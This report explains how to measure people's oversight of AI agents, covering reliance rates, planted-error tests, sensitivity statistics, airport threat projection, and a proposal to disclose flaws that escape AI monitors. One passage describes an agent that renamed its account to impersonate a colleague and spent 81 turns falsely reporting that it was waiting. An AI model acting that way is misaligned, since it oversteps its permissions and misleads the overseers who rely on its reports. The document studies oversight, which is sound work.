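Logs become much more useful when someone adds whether the agent was right. Here are invented counts for the two managers who each approved 190 of 200 ledger entries:

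| | Entry was right | Entry was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First manager approved | 188 | 2 |
| First manager rejected | 2 | 8 |
| Second manager approved | 152 | 38 |
| Second manager rejected | 8 | 2 |

Researchers call accepting wrong output over-reliance and rejecting right output under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both by telling right output from wrong and acting accordingly. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong output that the user accepts, which is 100% minus the detection rate. The under-reliance rate is the false-alarm rate.

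| | First manager | Second manager |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 190/200 = 95% | 190/200 = 95% |
| Over-reliance | 2/10 = 20% | 38/40 = 95% |
| Under-reliance | 2/190 = 1% | 8/160 = 5% |
| Correct decisions overall | 196/200 = 98% | 154/200 = 77% |

The second manager approved 95% of the right entries and 95% of the wrong ones, so the approvals contain no information about which entries are right. When errors are rare, the overall share of correct decisions (the last row) can be high even if nobody is catching the errors. Someone who approved everything from the first manager's agent without looking would still decide correctly 95% of the time, because only 10 entries were wrong. Over-reliance and under-reliance therefore need separate figures.

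Neither of these is the same as trust, which is an attitude. A manager may distrust the agent but approve its entries because the deadline is tonight. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that researchers often confuse these concepts when measuring them. The review doesn't count the studies that do so, but its selection suggests that few measure appropriate reliance directly. Out of 729 search results, 22 studies met its criteria, which included an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Many of the others failed for unrelated reasons, such as not testing people, but several were excluded because they measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind.

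Even of the 22 studies, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Like an approval rate, these figures don't reflect whether the AI was right. Twenty of the studies also collected ratings such as trust or confidence. Raees and Papangelis conclude that these ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately, since someone can have high trust in a system just because it tends to agree with them.

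Researchers also disagree about what counts as over-reliance. Suppose an AI gives a person 40 wrong answers and the person accepts 30 of them. In 20 of those 30 cases, the person had already made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer. In the other 10, the person switched from the right answer to the AI's wrong one. By the traditional definition, over-reliance is 30/40, or 75%. A newer definition considers only the 20 cases in which the person started out right. The person switched to the AI's answer in 10 of these and rejected it in the other 10, so over-reliance is 10/20, or 50%.

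The newer measure better isolates the AI's influence, but it requires people to answer before seeing the AI's answer, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies. People who delegate a task to an agent usually have no answer of their own to compare, so the traditional measure is often the only one available.

Most of the studies also used questions with a single right answer, while an agent's work can be partly right. The law firm's reconciliation met 11 of 24 criteria. Recording the manager's decision as one acceptance of one wrong answer would lose most of that detail. Listing the errors and recording what happened to each would be better.

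### Attention checks in code completion

*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared several log measures with known mistakes. Its code-completion tool, Clover, suggests the next line of a program as the user types. The user can press Tab to accept the line, type something else, or accept the line and then edit it. Clover occasionally made a deliberately unhelpful suggestion, such as code that decreases a counter when the student needed to increase it. A student who accepted this "attention check" without immediately changing it failed the check.

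The analysis covers 55 students in a first-year programming course, who had an hour to solve a standard exercise and didn't know about the checks. The table gives correlations based on how the students ranked on each measure.

| Log measure | Correlation with failing attention checks | Correlation with passing the exercise's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of suggestions accepted with Tab | 0.73 | −0.10 |
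| Average time before responding to a suggestion | −0.26 | −0.17 |

Students who pressed Tab more often failed far more checks. Those who took longer to respond failed somewhat fewer, but with only 55 students that relationship could be chance. The slower students also did slightly worse on the exercise according to the paper's results, though its discussion describes that relationship as positive. A quick response might come from a careless student or from a skilled one who recognizes a bad suggestion at once.

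The 0.73 correlation is weaker support for using acceptance rates than it looks, because part of it is arithmetic. If three students accepted 20%, 50% and 80% of suggestions at random, without reading them, they would fail about the same percentages of the attention checks. The two measures would correlate almost perfectly, even though none of the students paid more attention than the others. To find out who is reading, we have to compare how often each student accepts good suggestions and bad ones. A student who accepts 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones has good judgment despite a high acceptance rate.

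The attention checks are also limited, because they can count a sensible way of working as a failure. Students who ran their code more often did slightly better on the exercise (a correlation of 0.26) but also tended to fail more checks. They may have accepted suggestions quickly and relied on testing to find the mistakes. A student who accepts a faulty line fails the check even if they fix it a minute later.

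The acceptance rate also depends on how acceptance is defined. The average student kept 18.4 suggestions unchanged, accepted and then edited 17.7, accepted and then deleted 0.6, and ignored 36.3. The rate is about 50% if it includes every suggestion that students initially accepted, but about 25% if it includes only those they left unchanged, as Hutchison and colleagues define it. A dashboard that reported either figure as "the acceptance rate" could mislead anyone who assumed the other definition.

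Hutchison and colleagues conclude that no single measure reliably captures critical engagement. Their tool offered one line at a time. Supervising an agent that changes many files is a much larger task, with even more ways to check the work or miss something.

### Validating a measure against known errors

A log measure is evidence of effective oversight only after someone has shown that it differs between errors that users caught and errors they missed. These can be errors discovered later or errors planted as a test.

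Suppose a company has records of 100 known errors in reconciliations, of which users caught 40 and missed 60.

| What the log shows | Errors caught | Errors missed | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the user caught the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User spent over a minute before approving | 24 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 1.2 | 44% |
| User opened the document behind the entry | 32 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 4 | 73% |

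In this example, time would be nearly useless as evidence, while opening the right document would be fairly good evidence because it is specific to the task. A count of all the files a user opened wouldn't show whether they included the bill's addendum or only irrelevant receipts.

The result might not apply to payroll, where the important evidence may be somewhere else. A redesign could also invalidate it. If a new version of the software opened each document automatically, the log would show the same event for every user, and the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.

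A company can sometimes roughly gauge correctness without a list of known errors. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept 65.0% of an agent's lines in sessions where it wrote virtually all of the code, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they shared the writing. They note that the higher rate could mean either better code or less scrutiny. They also ran a security scanner, which found about 3.2 times as many new weaknesses per line in code that agents wrote almost alone as in shared code, and 3.8 times as many as in code that people wrote themselves.

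This makes it hard to believe that developers kept more of the code simply because it was better. It doesn't prove that they were less careful, because the projects may have differed and an automatic scanner raises some false alarms, but it is stronger evidence than the share of code they kept would be by itself.

### Gaming, privacy and differences between users

A validated measure can stop working once people know they are being judged by it. Suppose the company responds to its findings by requiring users to open the document behind every entry. Careless users can comply without reading. If users still catch only 40 of 100 errors, but now open the document for 38 of those 40 and for 51 of the 60 they miss, the likelihood ratio drops from 4 to about 1.12. A minimum time before approval would be even easier to satisfy, because users could simply wait.

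Anthropic advises regulators against requiring particular forms of supervision, such as human approval of every action, because such rules would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells an agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its own test with the dangerous command supports the advice.

Training agents to draw fewer interruptions could make their mistakes harder to notice, just as training them to draw fewer complaints could.

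Privacy limits what anyone can validate. Someone has to look at the work to decide whether an interruption was justified, and the work may contain a company's code or a client's accounts. For this reason, Anthropic's researchers couldn't inspect the sessions in their February study and relied on Claude's classifications. Baumann and colleagues could publish their sessions because the developers had opted in, but people willing to share their logs may supervise agents differently from those who aren't. An employer has more access than either group of researchers, though employees may reasonably object to a record of how long they paused over each line.

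Users also differ in how much autonomy they give agents. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much they gave in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. The rest includes measurement error and individual preferences about particular activities. If one team uses auto-approve twice as much as another, the difference may come from the developers' habits rather than the riskiness of their work.

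As with ratings of thoroughness, a change in one user's habits is therefore more informative than a difference between two users. Both comparisons require a log, but only 41 of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed (about 20%) said they logged or audited what their agents did.

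## Testing oversight with planted errors and independent checks

A reviewer can tell from a log whether oversight worked only if they know which of the agent's outputs were wrong. Real errors can take years to surface, so some researchers and companies plant errors deliberately. Dissanayake and colleagues put silent errors into a coding agent's work, and Anthropic's vendor inserted a dangerous command into each tester's session. An organization can run the same kind of test on its own staff.

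### How to run a planted-error test

Suppose the law firm wants to know how well its managers review the agent's reconciliations. The test has five steps:

1. Choose the types of error that matter. The firm might pick client advances booked as expenses, duplicated payments and invented figures, preferably based on mistakes the agent has really made.
2. Insert them into verified work. An accountant checks a set of reconciliations thoroughly, then alters some and leaves the rest alone. Without the first check, a manager who found a real error in an unaltered file would seem to have raised a false alarm.
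3. Keep reviewers unaware of which items are altered. Managers may know that the firm runs tests, but the altered files have to arrive in the usual queue and look like the agent's usual work.
4. Score hits and false alarms. The firm needs the false-alarm rate on the unaltered files as well as the detection rate, because a manager who rejected everything would find every error.
5. Remove the errors. The firm restores the correct version of every altered file and confirms that no planted error has reached its books or a client.

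A flag should count as a hit only if it points to the planted error. A manager who sends back a reconciliation because of a typing mistake hasn't noticed the missing $23,500.

### Working out sensitivity

Two reviewers can be equally good at telling right from wrong but have different detection rates, because one needs stronger evidence before objecting. Sensitivity, or $d'$, combines the detection rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$ into one figure that separates ability from willingness to object:

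$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, with a share $x$ of the area under the curve to its left. A reviewer who flags correct and incorrect work equally often has a $d'$ of 0.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the scores of an AI judge that rates teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores, said how far they agreed with each one and could revise their own. The researchers had changed 34 of the 120 AI scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told participants to verify the AI's scores because it could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors.

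The researchers excluded eight of the altered scores as invalid tests. Participants caught 44% of the other 26 and raised false alarms on 10% of the AI scores that were about right. Their sensitivity was therefore

$$d' = z(0.44) - z(0.10) \approx -0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13$$

A reviewer with this sensitivity who sees one altered score and one correct one should be more suspicious of the altered one about 79% of the time. Dong and colleagues directly measured 77%, so the simple model fits well.

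The participants were also reluctant to object. With their criterion at the midpoint, they would have caught about 71% of the planted errors but flagged 29% of the correct scores. Being more willing to object could not have made them reliable, because catching 90% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate takes a sensitivity of about 2.93, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026).

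Larger errors were easier to catch. Participants noticed 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, so a company could raise its detection rate just by planting more obvious errors.

Participants who noticed an error often did not revise their ratings. They changed their own score in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error, hardly more than the 17% where it was about right. This may not be a failure, because participants scored the videos before seeing the AI's scores, and those who were already right had nothing to revise. But an agent's user has to correct the errors in its work, so a test should record corrections separately from detections.

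The errors in this study were in an AI's judgments of other people's videos, not in work an agent had done for the participants, so the 44% is not an estimate of the share of an agent's errors that its users catch.

### How many errors to plant

If a manager catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%. The interval comes from Wilson's formula, in which $p$ is the share caught and $n$ is the number planted:

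$$\frac{p + \dfrac{1.96^2}{2n} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{1.96^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{1.96^2}{n}}$$

| Errors caught | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 22% to 61% |
| 20 of 50 | 28% to 54% |
| 40 of 100 | 31% to 50% |
| 80 of 200 | 33% to 47% |

If a second manager caught 12 of 20, the gap between the two could easily be due to chance. The formula also assumes the results are independent, which they would not be if the firm planted twenty copies of the same mistake.

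A test also needs enough unaltered work to measure $d'$ precisely. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases would have a standard error of about 0.25 for reviewers who catch half of the errors and have a false-alarm rate of 5%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the correct cases, because false alarms are rare. Using 400 correct cases would reduce the standard error to 0.16.

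The result also depends on what help the reviewers have. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organization with an excellent automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails, because its staff have had so little practice. With a weaker checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. Gan and Gan also cite some real-world evidence of this problem. In an observational study of colonoscopy, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. A company that expects people to take over when a tool fails should therefore test them without the tool.

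### Fake weapons in airport baggage

Planting signals to test people's vigilance is an old idea. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to work on radar monitoring and industrial inspection that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964. Its best-documented use is in airports, where a system called threat image projection adds a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately reveals whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.

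Airports typically insert images of fake threats into the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags. Many countries require this system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

The largest evaluation, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, covers about 1.2 million planted threats and 728 screeners over four years at one European airport. It first measured the reliability of the scores, which is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. It took about 100 planted threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which the researchers consider enough for a first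 indication or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 threats on average.

The researchers found that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes when a test is $k$ times as long. If 100 planted threats give a reliability of 0.7, then 20 give

$$r = \frac{k \times 0.7}{1 + (k - 1) \times 0.7} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{1 - 0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 0.32$$

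About two-thirds of the variation between people's scores would then be due to chance. If the same were true of reviewers of an agent's work, an employer that planted 20 errors per employee could learn something about a department but should not discipline anyone over the results.

Buser and colleagues then compared screeners' scores on planted threats with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of these items. Those who scored one standard deviation above average on planted threats had about 1.46 times the odds of finding an item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. But screeners caught a larger share of planted threats than of real items. The scores therefore help to rank screeners but overstate how many real threats they would catch.

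One reason may be that some of the planted threats look fake. Screeners who rated 600 images for Riz à Porta and colleagues judged about a third to be unrealistic, such as one of a gun lying in plain view on top of a small purse. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a later experiment in which threats were easier to spot if they lined up badly with the objects around them. Removing this flaw would raise the overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. A planted error in an agent's spreadsheet could have a similar flaw, for example if the accountant who inserted it rounded the figure differently from the agent.

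It is less clear whether threat image projection makes screeners better. It makes threats more common and gives screeners feedback, and both might help. Detection of planted threats rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognize the images. The study had no comparison group working without planted threats. Screeners also reject many bags for other reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid, so the system didn't record usable false-alarm rates and the researchers couldn't calculate $d'$.

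### Reviewing accepted work again

An organization can also measure oversight using the agent's real errors. A second person reviews a random sample of the work that users accepted, without knowing what the users thought of it. The reviewer can find kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.

Suppose the law firm's managers catch 60 errors and accept 1,000 entries. An outside accountant reviews 100 of the accepted entries and finds 4 wrong, which suggests that about 40 of the 1,000 are wrong. The managers' estimated detection rate is then 60/(60 + 40), or 60%.

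That estimate is rough because the accountant found only 4 errors in the sample. The true share of wrong entries could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%, which would put the managers' detection rate between 38% and 79%. The accountant may also miss errors. If they find only 70% of the errors in the sample, about 57 of the accepted entries are wrong and the managers' detection rate is 51%. When errors are rare, a second reviewer spends most of their time checking correct work, so it takes less effort to measure detection by planting errors.

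In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) argues that any claim about time saved by AI needs an audit of this kind, because skipping the checks also saves time. In one experiment, an AI reviewer checked briefs containing nine figures each. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. Anyone who measured only time would have concluded that the misinformed reviewer was doing better. The reviewer was a language model, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about people.

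### Checking the final state

For some tasks, a program can compare the final state of the files or accounts with what it should be, so nobody has to rely on what the agent or the user reports. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which such a check would have helped. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. Instead, it renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

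A check for the copied code and the running server would have shown that the task had failed, but it would have missed the renamed account, which the agent never changed back. To find side effects like this, the check has to compare everything the agent could have changed with its state before the run.

A final-state check can only be as good as its definition of the correct state. A check that required the law firm's two balances to agree would have passed the December reconciliation. To catch the problem, the firm would have needed to compare the advances account with the bills and their addendum.

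### Measuring the time to discovery

Effective oversight also has to find errors in time. Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace where 95 failed runs went wrong. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and its visible symptom appeared after a further 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it. A user watching for that evidence could have stepped in well before the end.

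It helps to break the response time into stages, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) does for an incident that OpenAI disclosed. An automated monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run was not stopped for another 2.5 hours. Faster detection would have made little difference to the total time.

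Average time to discovery can be misleading because it leaves out errors that nobody has found. If a firm finds 10 of 100 errors within a day and never finds the rest, its average is less than a day. The firm should report the average with an estimate of how many errors remain, which it can get by reviewing accepted work again.

### How much human review a target requires

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of an agent's work people need to review to meet a set reliability target. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and stated its confidence. A rule accepted answers above a confidence cutoff and sent the others to a clinician. The researchers chose the cutoff using some of the cases, then tested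 it on others.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to meet a target of 76%, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A leaderboard would not show this difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. An agent needs less review if its confidence is lower when it is wrong, because reviewers then spend less time on answers that were already right.

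The result depends on an assumption about how well the reviewers do. If $c$ is the share of cases accepted without review, $a$ is the agent's accuracy on those cases and $h$ is the share of reviewed cases that people get right, then

$$\text{reliability} = c\,a + (1 - c)\,h$$

Suppose the target is 76% overall reliability, and 70% of an agent's answers go through unreviewed, of which 80% are right. If reviewers get 90% of the remaining cases right, overall reliability is 83%. If they get only 60% right, it is 74%, which misses the target. Reviewers must get at least 67% right to reach it.

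Chatrath and colleagues recommend stating this minimum openly. A planted-error test could show whether reviewers meet it, as long as the test cases are as hard as those the agent passes to them.

### A proposal to disclose what escapes review

AI companies now use agents for much of their research, and people see very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research proposed that companies disclose how many planted flaws get past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

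Counting only the planted flaws that escape the whole system prevents a company from advertising just the detection rate of its strongest layer. Suppose monitors flag 90% of planted flaws, automatic filters pass half of those on to people, and people recognize 80% of the flaws they see. The company could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate for its monitors, but people would catch only 36% of the flaws (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8) and 64% would escape.

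The proposal would also have companies report how often staff reject flawed plans that testers have planted among an agent's own. This would cover decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to release a model. Apollo has already tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors with planted failures, but according to the report, nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Apollo would presumably get work from such a requirement. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government standards center to develop the measures, which companies don't have to report yet.

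### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is a duty to make awareness possible, and question whether the Act should regulate the bias itself. Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

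None of these duties sets a detection rate that overseers must reach. As Gan and Gan described the Act in September 2026, it also doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work. Making overseers aware of automation bias is a poor substitute for measuring how many errors they catch, since Gan and Gan cite research in which training and instructions had not prevented the bias.

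The law is more demanding in some other fields. The EU sets a minimum detection rate for baggage screeners. In the United States, clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator already knows, and nuclear reactor operators have to pass an operating test every year. Similar rules for people who oversee AI agents would therefore have precedents, though an error in a legal memo is much harder to define than a gun in a suitcase.

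### Objections to planting errors

A planted-error test covers only the types of error it includes, and the overall detection rate depends on their mix. Suppose managers catch 80% of duplicated payments but only 10% of errors caused by an unopened document. A test with nine duplicated payments for every unopened-document error would give a detection rate of 73%, while the reverse mix would give 17%. The firm should report the detection rate for each type separately. Reviewing a random sample of accepted work can reveal types of error that the test left out.

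Planting errors also makes errors more common, which tends to make people catch a larger share of them. The EduPanel study altered more than a quarter of the AI's scores. If errors were rarer and the same participants became one standard deviation stricter about what counted as an error, their detection rate would fall from 44% to 12% and their false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%, but their sensitivity would still be 1.13. Sensitivity is therefore better than the detection rate for comparing tests with different error frequencies, but it doesn't show how many errors people will catch in everyday work.

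Airports avoid part of this problem by planting threats all the time, which makes the higher frequency a normal part of the job. But reviewers who suspect an item is a test may still look harder at it, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that such tests probably overstate real detection rates.

Planted errors can also do harm. A false figure could end up in a tax return, or another agent could copy it into a second file before anyone removes it. Testers can reduce the risk by altering copies and holding back the results until they have restored the correct version. They should simulate actions that can't be undone, such as payments.

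Employees may resent being tricked, especially if they spend an hour tracing an error their employer planted. The firm can tell them in advance that it runs tests, reveal each planted error promptly and use the results to improve the review process. Some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores on similar tests, which gives them a reason to learn what the tests look like.

The hardest objection to rebut is that many tasks have no single correct answer. The experts in the EduPanel study agreed only moderately about the videos before seeing the AI's scores (0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One researcher set the correct scores, partly using the AI's comments. The results were almost the same when Dong and colleagues instead used the experts' average or most common score, but they had already dropped planted errors where the experts' consensus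 was unclear.

People may also change their standards while working, as some participants in the Microsoft studies did when they accepted a good-enough answer. Laux and Ruschemeier see the same difficulty in enforcing Article 14, because proving that someone relied too much on an AI often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

Most open-ended tasks have parts that are clearly right or wrong. Citing a nonexistent case in a legal memo is an error, even though there may be no single best memo, and so is emailing a client without permission. An organization can plant errors of this kind, have several experts judge the rest of the work, and report how often the experts disagree. The detection rate then applies only to the clear errors.

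### Choosing between two review interfaces

Suppose a company is choosing between two ways of showing users an agent's work. The first gives a short summary, and the second lists each claim next to its source. The company assigns users to one or the other at random and gives each group 200 items with a planted error and 400 without. These are invented results:

| | Summary | Claims with sources |
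|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Planted errors caught | 80 of 200 (40%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| False alarms | 20 of 400 (5%) | 32 of 400 (8%) |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| Average review time per item | 3 min | 4 min |

Users prefer the summary, but their error detection rate is 25 percentage points lower with it (95% interval roughly 15 to 35, if the judgments are independent). Users of the second interface also raise more false alarms, so some of the difference could come from their being more willing to object. But their sensitivity is 0.40 higher (interval 0.03 to 0.77), so they also seem better at telling errors from correct work.

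If the agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 tasks and users perform as they did in the test, the summary leaves 60 errors in the work and the second interface leaves 35. The second interface adds 1,000 minutes of review. It also causes 27 more false alarms, which add 270 minutes if each takes 10 minutes to resolve. The company spends 1,270 minutes to catch 25 more errors, or about 51 minutes per error. Lijo calls this kind of figure a break-even defect cost. The second interface is worth using if fixing a missed error later would cost more than the value of 51 minutes of work, and the law firm's $23,500 surely exceeds that.

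The satisfaction scores still matter, because people may not use an interface they dislike. If more than 38% of users stopped checking altogether when given the second interface, the rest would catch fewer than 40 of the 100 errors, and the summary would be the safer choice.
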